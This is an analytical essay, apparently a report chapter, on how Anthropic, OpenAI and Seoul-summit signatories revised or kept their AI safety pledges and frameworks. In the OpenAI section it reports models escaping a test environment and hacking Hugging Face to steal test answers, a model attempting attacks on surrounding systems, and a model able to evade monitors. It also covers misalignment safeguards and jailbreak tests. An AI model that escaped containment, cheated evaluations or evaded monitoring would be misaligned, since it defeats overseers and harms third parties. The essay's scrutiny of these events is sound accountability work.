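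If AI ability rose by 10 points a year in that period on some agreed scale, a model would have to make it rise by 20. Suppose a model doubles what each researcher gets done, but ability rises by only 14 points because the researchers still share the same computers. Readers could have taken version 3.0 to cover this case. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic made clear that it meant a doubling of progress, not of researchers' productivity. The company called this a clarification, but it chose the threshold that is probably harder to reach.

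The timing of the change looks suspicious. On 10 February, two weeks before it removed the lower threshold, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, didn't cross that threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

However, Anthropic gained little by dropping it. If a model had crossed the lower threshold, the company would have had to write a case explaining how it was controlling the risk of the model pursuing harmful aims of its own. Anthropic published such a report for Opus 4.6 on the same day as its announcement, and version 3.0 made the subject a regular part of Risk Reports.

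### Reports in place of a pause

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic describes the dangers of its models, the protections in place and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The reports cover every publicly released model, and unreleased models whose use inside the company adds significant risk.

The chief executive and one other officer normally approve a report. They must also get the agreement of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. In that case, Anthropic must also describe what it knows about its competitors' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation. These requirements make it harder to use the argument quietly than it was in 2024, when Anthropic added it to the policy in a footnote.

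The reports are closer to arguments than checklists. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers misalignment, meaning that a model has aims its developers did not intend. In one heading, it describes catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". That is frank for a company publication, but Anthropic can now publish such doubts and continue, whereas under earlier versions of its policy inadequate safeguards were a reason to stop.

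Outside reviewers could test these arguments, but version 3.0 requires a review only if a report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would need. Anthropic decides whether each condition holds. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see everything except what the company withholds for legal reasons. Anthropic asks them to publish their criticism within 30 days but can act without waiting for it.

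In April, version 3.2 strengthened this promise by giving the Trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. A company that wanted the reviews only for show would have had little reason to give the Trust that power.

### Anthropic's reasons and the objections to them

Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because dangerous abilities had proved hard to measure, governments had done little, and a company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone.

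Biology is one area where a model's risk is hard to measure. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological capability, so the company can no longer argue strongly that they are safe. Passing those tests doesn't show that they are dangerous either. A laboratory trial gives better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time it ends.

Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold is a weak reason for dropping a promise to pause, because Anthropic had already handled such uncertainty once, by adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Anthropic's answer is that it had hoped crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and an uncertain finding was unlikely to persuade them. A precaution that was manageable for Anthropic at the third level might, at a higher one, mean pausing alone for years.

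Anthropic argued that if one company stopped while careless rivals went ahead, those rivals would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. But Anthropic conceded in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", and its existing competitor clause would have covered it. Anthropic also already knew it had competitors when it made the commitment in 2023.

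Anthropic replies that it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels. It could have kept the old structure and defined the fourth level loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose. That is a good reason to change the text early, since people can respond to an announced change more easily than to a broken promise. It is a weaker reason to remove the general rule instead of narrowing the exception.

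The promises in the appendix are meant to stop companies from each citing the others as a reason to go ahead. Anthropic commits to matching competitors that can show they are safe, but admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they are safe.

Anthropic supported its claim about the cost of safeguards by citing RAND, which found that the fifth of its security levels is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. The security that Anthropic moved to the industry list is roughly RAND's fourth level. A company acting alone may also be unable to reach that level, but the quoted finding doesn't show this.

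The complaint about government is easier to accept, since President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Some states did pass laws requiring companies to publish safety frameworks, but none of the laws Anthropic mentions would have made its rivals pause alongside it.

Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research institute, believe the old pause commitment was always conditional. If they are right, version 3.0 removed less than many critics thought. But Williams and Freund also hold Anthropic partly responsible for the critics' misunderstanding of the commitment.

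Anthropic disclosed this large material change. The changelog describes version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite, and the accompanying announcement never uses the word "pause". But the policy's introduction plainly explains that the old version had committed Anthropic to safeguards regardless of what its rivals did, and that the new one does not.

### From version 3.1 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified the research threshold and stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company has that freedom, so the statement reassured readers but added no commitment.

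Version 3.3, on 26 May, changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons and the rules for updating a risk assessment between reports. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and probably changed the dates that reports cover and the rules for redactions. Anthropic lists both among its recent policy changes in the August Risk Report, but neither appears in its log entries for versions 3.1 to 3.3.

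Anthropic last updated its web page about the policy on 2 December 2026, two days after Amodei announced the slowdown, and the page still listed version 3.4 as the current text. The policy therefore contains none of the measures he announced, and Anthropic could drop them without revising the policy.

### Goals that Anthropic sets and grades

Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic reports on its own progress and promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal easier simply because the company can't reach it.

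Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of goals the company has completed or substantially changed, lists one goal as completed almost three months early. The goal was to find ways past Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people to report such flaws. Anthropic built an automated system and compared its results with those from bounties it had run from April to September.

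| Goal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Launch research projects on unusually strong security | Met by 2 April 2026, then replaced with more detailed goals |
| Report internally on how changes to data retention could improve safeguards | Met by 2 April 2026 |
| Match the bug bounty at finding ways past the filters, by 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development, by 15 January 2027 | Added on 19 October 2026 |

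The last of these comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

The goals vary a lot in difficulty. Any company with a budget can launch a research project, but beating hundreds of outside experts required solving a research problem, and Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Meeting such a goal early is evidence that the Roadmap affects what Anthropic's staff work on, although the company judged its own results.

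None of the four goals limits what Anthropic may train or release. Anthropic could meet all four on time and still sell a model that its own industry list would keep off the market.

### The slowdown

On 10 November 2026, less than nine months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its share offering that it had met the new research threshold. It based this finding on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had written that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold itself. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the prospectus with documents about that model.

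Under version 2.2, a finding like this would probably have required Anthropic to have stronger safeguards ready before it trained the next model, unless it used the competitor clause. Under the new policy, the finding mainly led to further plans and reports. Even the mandatory outside review depends on a particular model reaching the threshold, so a finding about the company's future progress doesn't clearly trigger it.

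Anthropic had begun to slow down by then. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work.

Later in September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that spending more on safety was no longer enough, and that companies also had to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work could keep up. He committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that some had started work by November.

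He announced several more measures in that second essay, on 30 November:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company may extend the delay if its safety and security work hasn't gone well enough by then.
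- It paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
- Having already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, it began to move more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

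Press coverage partly blurred the difference between delaying pretraining and pausing general release. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, led with training, while other headlines led with releases. Delaying pretraining postpones a model that doesn't exist yet, whereas pausing general release is expensive because it holds back a finished model while rivals sell theirs. The old commitment had never required Anthropic to accept that kind of expense.

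Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the training delay and that six weeks was "very substantial" in such a close race. In February, Anthropic had warned that a company pausing alone might make the world less safe. The two positions are compatible, because choosing a pause of known length is a smaller sacrifice than promising to stop for as long as the safeguards take. But the delay shows that Anthropic can exercise some restraint without waiting for its rivals.

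### Fourteen days or ninety

The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors that do the same in turn. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more powerful model to build its successors. Anthropic's experiment is about a sixth to a quarter as long.

If Northlake finishes a new model every 90 days, a 14-day wait leaves each model 76 days to help build its successor. A 60-day wait leaves 30 days, and a 90-day wait leaves none. Northlake could still use its older models during the wait.

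Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer hopelessly inadequate. He compared it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. If runaway self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to 84 days.

Amodei had called the wait only a "first small step". RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, objected to judging the slowdown by one measure. He pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from building more capable models to safety, which is a considerable sacrifice. That is a fair defence of the package as a whole, but 14 days is still not long enough to find a serious fault in a model that is hard to test.

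Critics also disagree about what the extra time is for. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by the blogger quoted earlier as thezvi, argues that Anthropic looks good to people who think its present methods can solve the problem if applied carefully. A few extra weeks of careful work are worth much less to someone who thinks the methods themselves fall short. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his response to the November essay, calls even the standard that Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate".

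After the earlier pause, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions" (Fortune, 2026). Legislators and competitors can't plan around a pause that a company hasn't yet decided to make, even though that company may be just as careful as one that pauses because it promised to.

### The share listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. They rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. A listed company's shareholders want growth, which is a reason to release models quickly. But they could also lose a lot of money if there were a serious accident or a hostile law, so the company has a reason to look careful too.

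Either motive could have affected the timing, as could pressure from critics. Nolan reported that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's offices on the day of the listing, and that a coalition had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The price rise shows that the announcement didn't frighten investors that morning, but not why Anthropic made the decision. Rumours about a breakthrough in codebreaking were also circulating.

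### Lowball bid, repricing or small promise

Version 3.0 was a renegotiation, because Anthropic loosened terms on which other people had relied. Amodei's second essay contains unusually direct evidence that the company's promises helped it recruit. He wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Anyone who joined because of the pause commitment had already taken the job when Anthropic removed the commitment.

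The best evidence that the original promise was a lowball bid comes from Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0. The company wrote that it knew from the start that some later safeguards would probably be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone, and that it had hoped governments would help by then. But it had promised to stop if it didn't have the safeguards, so the promise was still honest if Anthropic intended to stop when the help didn't come.

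Suppose Northlake made the same promise and saw a 70% chance that it couldn't build the safeguards alone. If it also saw a 50% chance that governments would then step in, it had a 35% chance of having to stop. Even if it would never have stopped, there was a 65% chance that it wouldn't have to break the promise, which passes the 50% test that Ayres and Klass propose for honest promises. The promise would still have been misleading if the managers had already decided to break it in the other 35% of cases, because listeners may assume that a promiser has no plan to break its word.

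No public record shows that Anthropic's leaders had made such a decision in 2023. They built the third-level safeguards, then changed the policy openly and before they reached the higher thresholds. The political climate had also changed. This evidence fits an honest revision better than a planned lowball bid, though Anthropic seems to have made the promise without working out what it would do if no help came. The replacement is also less useful to the people relying on it, since a Risk Report can describe a model's dangers without requiring Anthropic to hold the model back.

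The 14-day wait is close to the opposite of a lowball bid because it is small and specific, and Anthropic can almost certainly keep it. Its weaknesses are that Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and that outsiders can't see what its researchers run on its computers. Embedded evaluators could check this if Anthropic lets them look and publish their findings. Anthropic could also end the wait without breaking its word, because it calls the wait an experiment.

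Anthropic can't renegotiate the training delay, because it is an action and not a promise, but outsiders can ask what it achieved. If pretraining starts in January, Anthropic could publish the security and alignment standard it thought it hadn't met in November, with evidence that it now does. If it gives only a start date, outsiders won't be able to tell whether training started because the safeguards were ready or because the six weeks had run out.

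## OpenAI's computing pledge and its Preparedness Framework

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligent AI, meaning AI much more capable than people. This promise required a sacrifice from the first day, because a chip running safety experiments can't serve customers or train the next model at the same time. Anthropic's pause commitment, by contrast, would have required little of the company until a model became dangerous.

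### A fifth of what?

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of superalignment in four years. OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

The clearest part of the pledge is its base, the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. But the South China Morning Post reported the pledge as 20% of the power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include later purchases. If a company made the same pledge when it had 1,000 chips and had 10,000 four years later, it would owe 200 chips under the original base and 2,000 if later purchases counted.

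The period that the 20% covers is less clear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited a person familiar with the team's work who said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. For Northlake, 20% a year would mean running 200 chips throughout. At 5% a year, it would run only 50, which would be 0.5% of the chips it owned by the end.

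OpenAI also called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. It could therefore have counted those teams' computing power toward the pledge too, and it did not name anyone to do the counting.

### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team received a much smaller share through the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for more between budget rounds, executives routinely refused. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

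The sources disagreed about when the computing shortages started. Five said they got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who then returned. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share of computing power. Another source said the shortages had existed from the beginning. If that is right, the boardroom fight can't explain why OpenAI didn't keep its pledge.

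Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned those who remained.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, answered Leike in a public post. They thanked him, said OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work, and put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. That emphasis is defensible, but it doesn't explain what happened to the pledged computing power.

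Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said that he hadn't known about this term, and that OpenAI had never used it and was changing it. Employees are often the only people who know whether a company has kept a promise of resources, so a term that discourages them from criticising it makes such a promise easier to break, whatever the term's purpose.

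### A lowball bid or a careless one

The pledge does badly on most of the six tests. It had no exit terms, but its wording was so loose that OpenAI hardly needed any. OpenAI could benefit immediately, since the announcement also advertised for researchers. The promise became a burden as soon as the team asked for chips, and the reported refusals all reduced the computing power the team got. Altman and Brockman offered more testing in place of the pledge, but did not say how much.

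There is little evidence about what insiders expected. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as writing at the launch that "20% of compute is not a small amount", so he seems to have taken the promise seriously. But he didn't control the budget, and nobody has published what the people who did were planning.

The missing formula suggests at least carelessness. To keep the promise, OpenAI would have had to turn 20% into a number of chips for each quarter, and the team apparently never saw such a number. Executives may never have intended to deliver, or they may have announced an impressive figure before anyone worked out what it would cost. The company's budgets for late 2023 would help show which explanation is right. If OpenAI reserved only a small fraction of the promised computing power, it was unlikely to keep the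 promise even when it made it, which is the standard Ayres and Klass would apply.

The pledge's four-year period runs until July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim to have met it by counting a large amount of work by other teams in the final year.

### Four risk levels

Five months after the computing pledge, OpenAI published its first frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The company promised to rate each model, both with and without safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

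If Northlake had these rules and its new model rated high for hacking, it could keep developing the model but could release it only after adding safeguards and repeating the tests to show that the risk had fallen to medium.

OpenAI promised to test models before, during and after training, including whenever their effective compute more than doubled. The tests would cover versions fine-tuned (given extra training) for the misuse being tested, since a determined attacker might fine-tune a model the same way. Independent auditors would check the results, and staff would rehearse emergencies about once a year.

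The beta also included a hypothetical case in which the company's Preparedness team forecasts that a model will reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards can keep the risk at high or below, and an outside auditor, if a qualified one exists, confirms this before development continues. OpenAI faced almost the same situation less than three years later, after it had changed the rules.

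### The 2025 rewrite

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the new version, dated 15 April 2025, as having a sharper focus and "stronger requirements". The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) itself loosened some of the company's promises and tightened others.

| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
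| Areas with thresholds | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Condition for release | A rating of medium or lower with safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| When to test | Throughout training, including at each doubling of effective compute | Before release, and during development if forecasts justify it |
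| Fine-tuning for misuse | Part of the tests | An example of what to do if OpenAI will release the weights |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted and can get it |
| Emergency drills | About once a year | A lower priority than continuous testing of safeguards |
| Competitor clause | None | Included |

OpenAI gave reasons for several of these changes. It said it needed automated tests to keep up with more frequent model releases. It dropped nuclear weapons from the main list because much of the relevant information is secret and the materials are hard to get. Persuasion was removed because it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and OpenAI said it would deal with it through its rules for using its products.

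It also said the old way of judging safeguards, by repeating the capability tests with the safeguards switched on, was a "flawed approach". The criticism is reasonable because a model may refuse every question in a standard test and still answer someone who knows a jailbreak. But the new rule lets OpenAI decide how much risk is small enough, while the old one at least required a particular result.

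OpenAI removed the two lower levels because they had played no practical part in its work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique by Mowshowitz, replies that the levels had helped people think about how dangerous models were. Without them, a reader can tell that a model is below the "high" level but not how close it is to reaching it.

OpenAI made some changes silently. The changelog covers the changes to the risk levels, areas and drills, but not the removal of the doubling rule or the promised audits. It describes the new rules on fine-tuning only as part of giving "more detail" about how OpenAI draws out a model's abilities.

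OpenAI also promised to write reports on models' abilities and safeguards, and to investigate violations that employees report. It also made one definition stricter. In the beta, one way for a model to be rated critical in cybersecurity was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". In version 2, doing so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" is enough, which a model could achieve sooner.

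### OpenAI's competitor clause

Under the new clause, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a model with high or critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

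Suppose Northlake adopts OpenAI's clause and requires filters that block 99% of dangerous requests, while Southmere sells an equally dangerous model with filters that block 80%. Northlake could lower its standard to 85% but not to 75%, so Southmere couldn't cite Northlake as a reason to go below 80%. Anthropic's 2024 clause had no floor, and it applied even when a rival was only about to cross a threshold. OpenAI's clause does have a floor, but it is only as high as the least careful rival's safeguards.

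The changelog describes the clause as a clarification of OpenAI's focus on "marginal risk", the danger its models add to what already exists. But the clause was a new term, because the beta had no such exception.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was the first model it treated as having high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached this level but couldn't rule it out, according to the safety report published with it, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

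The framework's table of consequences has a safeguards column, which requires protection against misalignment before OpenAI makes large-scale internal use of a model rated high in cybersecurity. This is meant to stop a model with aims of its own from using its hacking skills against the company's controls. The neighbouring risks column describes this danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over a long period without human direction. The safeguards column doesn't repeat that condition.

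OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had always meant to require these safeguards only for models with both abilities. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, so it concluded that the requirement didn't apply.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated its framework and therefore SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group argued OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already led the rankings for completing tasks alone. The group added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the rule didn't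 look ambiguous to him. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, names Mowshowitz and Adler as two others who reached the same conclusion.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had shown no long-range autonomy.

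OpenAI's reading has some support in the text, since the risk column explains what the safeguard is for. But an appendix to the framework counts against it by listing ways to show that a misaligned model couldn't cause severe harm. The first is to show through tests of long-range autonomy that the model can't act alone. If a developer can meet the requirement by showing that a model lacks autonomy, the requirement presumably covers models that lack it. OpenAI would then have needed good tests of autonomy, and it admitted in the system card that it had no robust ones.

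OpenAI also treated its two uncertainties differently. It assumed that the model might have high hacking ability because it couldn't rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. The system card reports that testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, saw the model still finding new results on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. This makes long-range autonomy harder to dismiss, though it isn't the same as running an attack without direction.

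OpenAI monitored the model's use inside the company, but only retrospectively. It conceded that this wouldn't have been adequate for the formal safeguards report that the framework calls for.

No authority appears to have settled the dispute. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and Gallagher points out that no independent body can resolve such disagreements before a model is released.

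### From Hugging Face to Astra

In July 2026, two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a test environment. They hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The disputed safeguards were meant to prevent this kind of event, though it doesn't show that OpenAI misread its framework in February. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

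Some critics thought these models had already reached the critical threshold. The 2025 framework's definition of critical covers a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. It also still covers a model that can exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*) that on a plain reading the models met the definition, though he conceded that the phrase about severity left room for dispute. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about the threshold, but later said it had rated Sol as high.

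OpenAI's own statements show that another model, Astra, first approached the critical threshold and then reached it:

- 7 August: In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company says it can't rule out that Astra is critical. It pauses work on Astra that doesn't yet meet stricter security rules.
- 18 August: OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discloses a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run is still on hold.
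- 28 August: OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had paused.
- 1 September: In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concludes that Astra meets the critical threshold. In tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them.
- 3 September: OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

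### What the framework required

In version 2, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a critical model until it had specified safeguards and security standards for that level. It also needed sufficient safeguards during development. The framework describes standards only for high models, so OpenAI still had to write the stricter standards for critical models.

OpenAI's two-week pause covered only some training, not all development of Astra. The company cited both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Smaller-scale work then continued under tighter controls while the larger runs remained on hold.

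OpenAI could argue that this was enough. The halt applies only until the company has specified the necessary standards, and it may have done so internally by 7 August. It could also say that the rule didn't apply until 1 September, when it formally found Astra to be critical. But none of its posts about Astra sets out a critical standard in the detail that the framework gives for high models, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI wrote the standard before continuing the work, as it had promised, or while the work went on.

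OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. This figure is separate from OpenAI's 2023 pledge, which was a fifth of all the computing power the company had secured. In tests designed to draw models into attacking surrounding systems instead of doing their task, Sol attempted attacks 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol.

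OpenAI judged that these and other protections made Astra safe enough to release. It acknowledged that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to. Under the beta, OpenAI would have needed to bring Astra's rating down to medium before releasing it, and would have promised an independent audit of the test results. Since April 2025, OpenAI had only needed to judge for itself that the safeguards were sufficient.

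### The missing new version

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model became critical, but it released Astra without doing so. On 18 August it said it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite in progress. In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release, but it appears not to have released a new version of the framework by early December.

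It is also unclear who is responsible for the work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) but didn't dispute that senior staff in separate teams now handle biological and cyber risks. The framework's beta version had given the Preparedness team the daily work of testing and forecasting. Version 2 doesn't assign the team any duties by name, so splitting it up wouldn't have violated the framework.

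### The framework and the six tests

OpenAI had probably benefited from having a framework before each of these episodes. The other five tests are more informative:

| Test | April 2025 rewrite | GPT-5.3-Codex | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit terms | OpenAI could amend the beta | Wording loose enough to dispute | The halt ends once OpenAI has specified new standards |
| Insiders' expectations | The beta called its thresholds speculative | OpenAI says it always meant the narrower rule | OpenAI expected to revise the rules first |
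| Timing | Three months before its first release of a model treated as high | In the safety report published with the model | Rewrite announced 11 days after the first warning |
| Direction | Both ways | Looser | Stricter controls, but no new text yet |
| Substitute protection | Partial | Monitoring after the event | Extensive |

The Codex episode looks the most like renegotiation by a bidder that wants easier terms. OpenAI announced the narrower reading only when the broader one would have required safeguards it didn't have. But OpenAI itself pointed out the problem, in a document that critics were certain to read. Drafts or emails from April 2025 that tied the safeguards to long-range autonomy would support OpenAI's account.

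The rewrite of the framework is harder to classify, because OpenAI replaced a weak method of judging safeguards but also quietly dropped the promised audits. Its conduct over Astra doesn't look much like a lowball bid, since it delayed valuable training and paid for extensive monitoring. But it had promised a halt and carried out only a partial pause. If the next version of the framework requires only a partial pause at the critical level, OpenAI will have changed its promise to match what it did.

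## The Seoul summit promises of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Google had published its first safety framework four days earlier, while Meta and xAI had none. The commitments look more like a public tender than any other AI pledge does, because many companies accepted the same specification and deadline.

### A tender that everyone won

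The Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, contains eight numbered commitments. The signatories promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how they would keep their models below them. If they couldn't, they would, "in the extreme", "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". All sixteen signatories therefore committed to pausing in that case, including companies that had never published a safety policy.

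The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* exempted developers that had "already done so", which meant this part of the promise required nothing new from Google.

Each signatory chose its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". This is like a city asking for bids on a bridge and letting each builder decide how much traffic it must carry. The text does say that outsiders or insiders should be able to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and that a company that changes its approach must explain why in public. But companies have mostly failed to define their limits clearly. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on how well they defined the risk the company would tolerate, and none scored above 25%.

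The Seoul commitments carry no penalty, so a signatory that published nothing lost only some reputation. No company lost out to a rival bidder, so the pressure to underbid was weaker than in a real auction.

The companies may still have gained some regulatory restraint. For its article *AI Seoul Summit*, Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Officials were using the pledge to answer a question about regulation, though this doesn't prove that it delayed a law. They had reason to be wary of such pledges, because Politico had reported weeks earlier that three of four developers had yet to give the British safety institute the early access to models that they had agreed to at the previous summit.

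### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 without a safety report, and published the details in stages:

- 2 April: A spokesperson says that a report is "forthcoming".
- 16 April: Google publishes a six-page model card, a summary of how it built and tested the model.
- 28 April: Google adds a 17-page document on its tests for dangerous abilities.
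- Late June: Google publishes a longer technical report.

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) cites promises Google had made about such reports in the 2023 White House pledges, a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies, and the Seoul commitments. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Google's reply that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its testers included the UK AI Security Institute.

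Whether Google broke its promise depends partly on what counts as a release. The Seoul text calls for public reporting but sets no date. Google called the March model a "preview", and its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) scheduled the detailed technical report for after the model family became generally available, so by that schedule the report wasn't due in March. But anyone could already use the model, so the public was exposed to whatever risks it had. If Northlake could avoid reporting by calling its product a preview, it could sell it for a year before explaining how it had tested it. The lawmakers asked Google to close this gap by defining deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible.

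They also objected that Google hadn't named its outside testers. The April document mentioned "third-party external testers" without identifying them, according to TIME, and Google named several only after the letter. The Seoul text requires companies to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", but doesn't clearly require them to name those outsiders.

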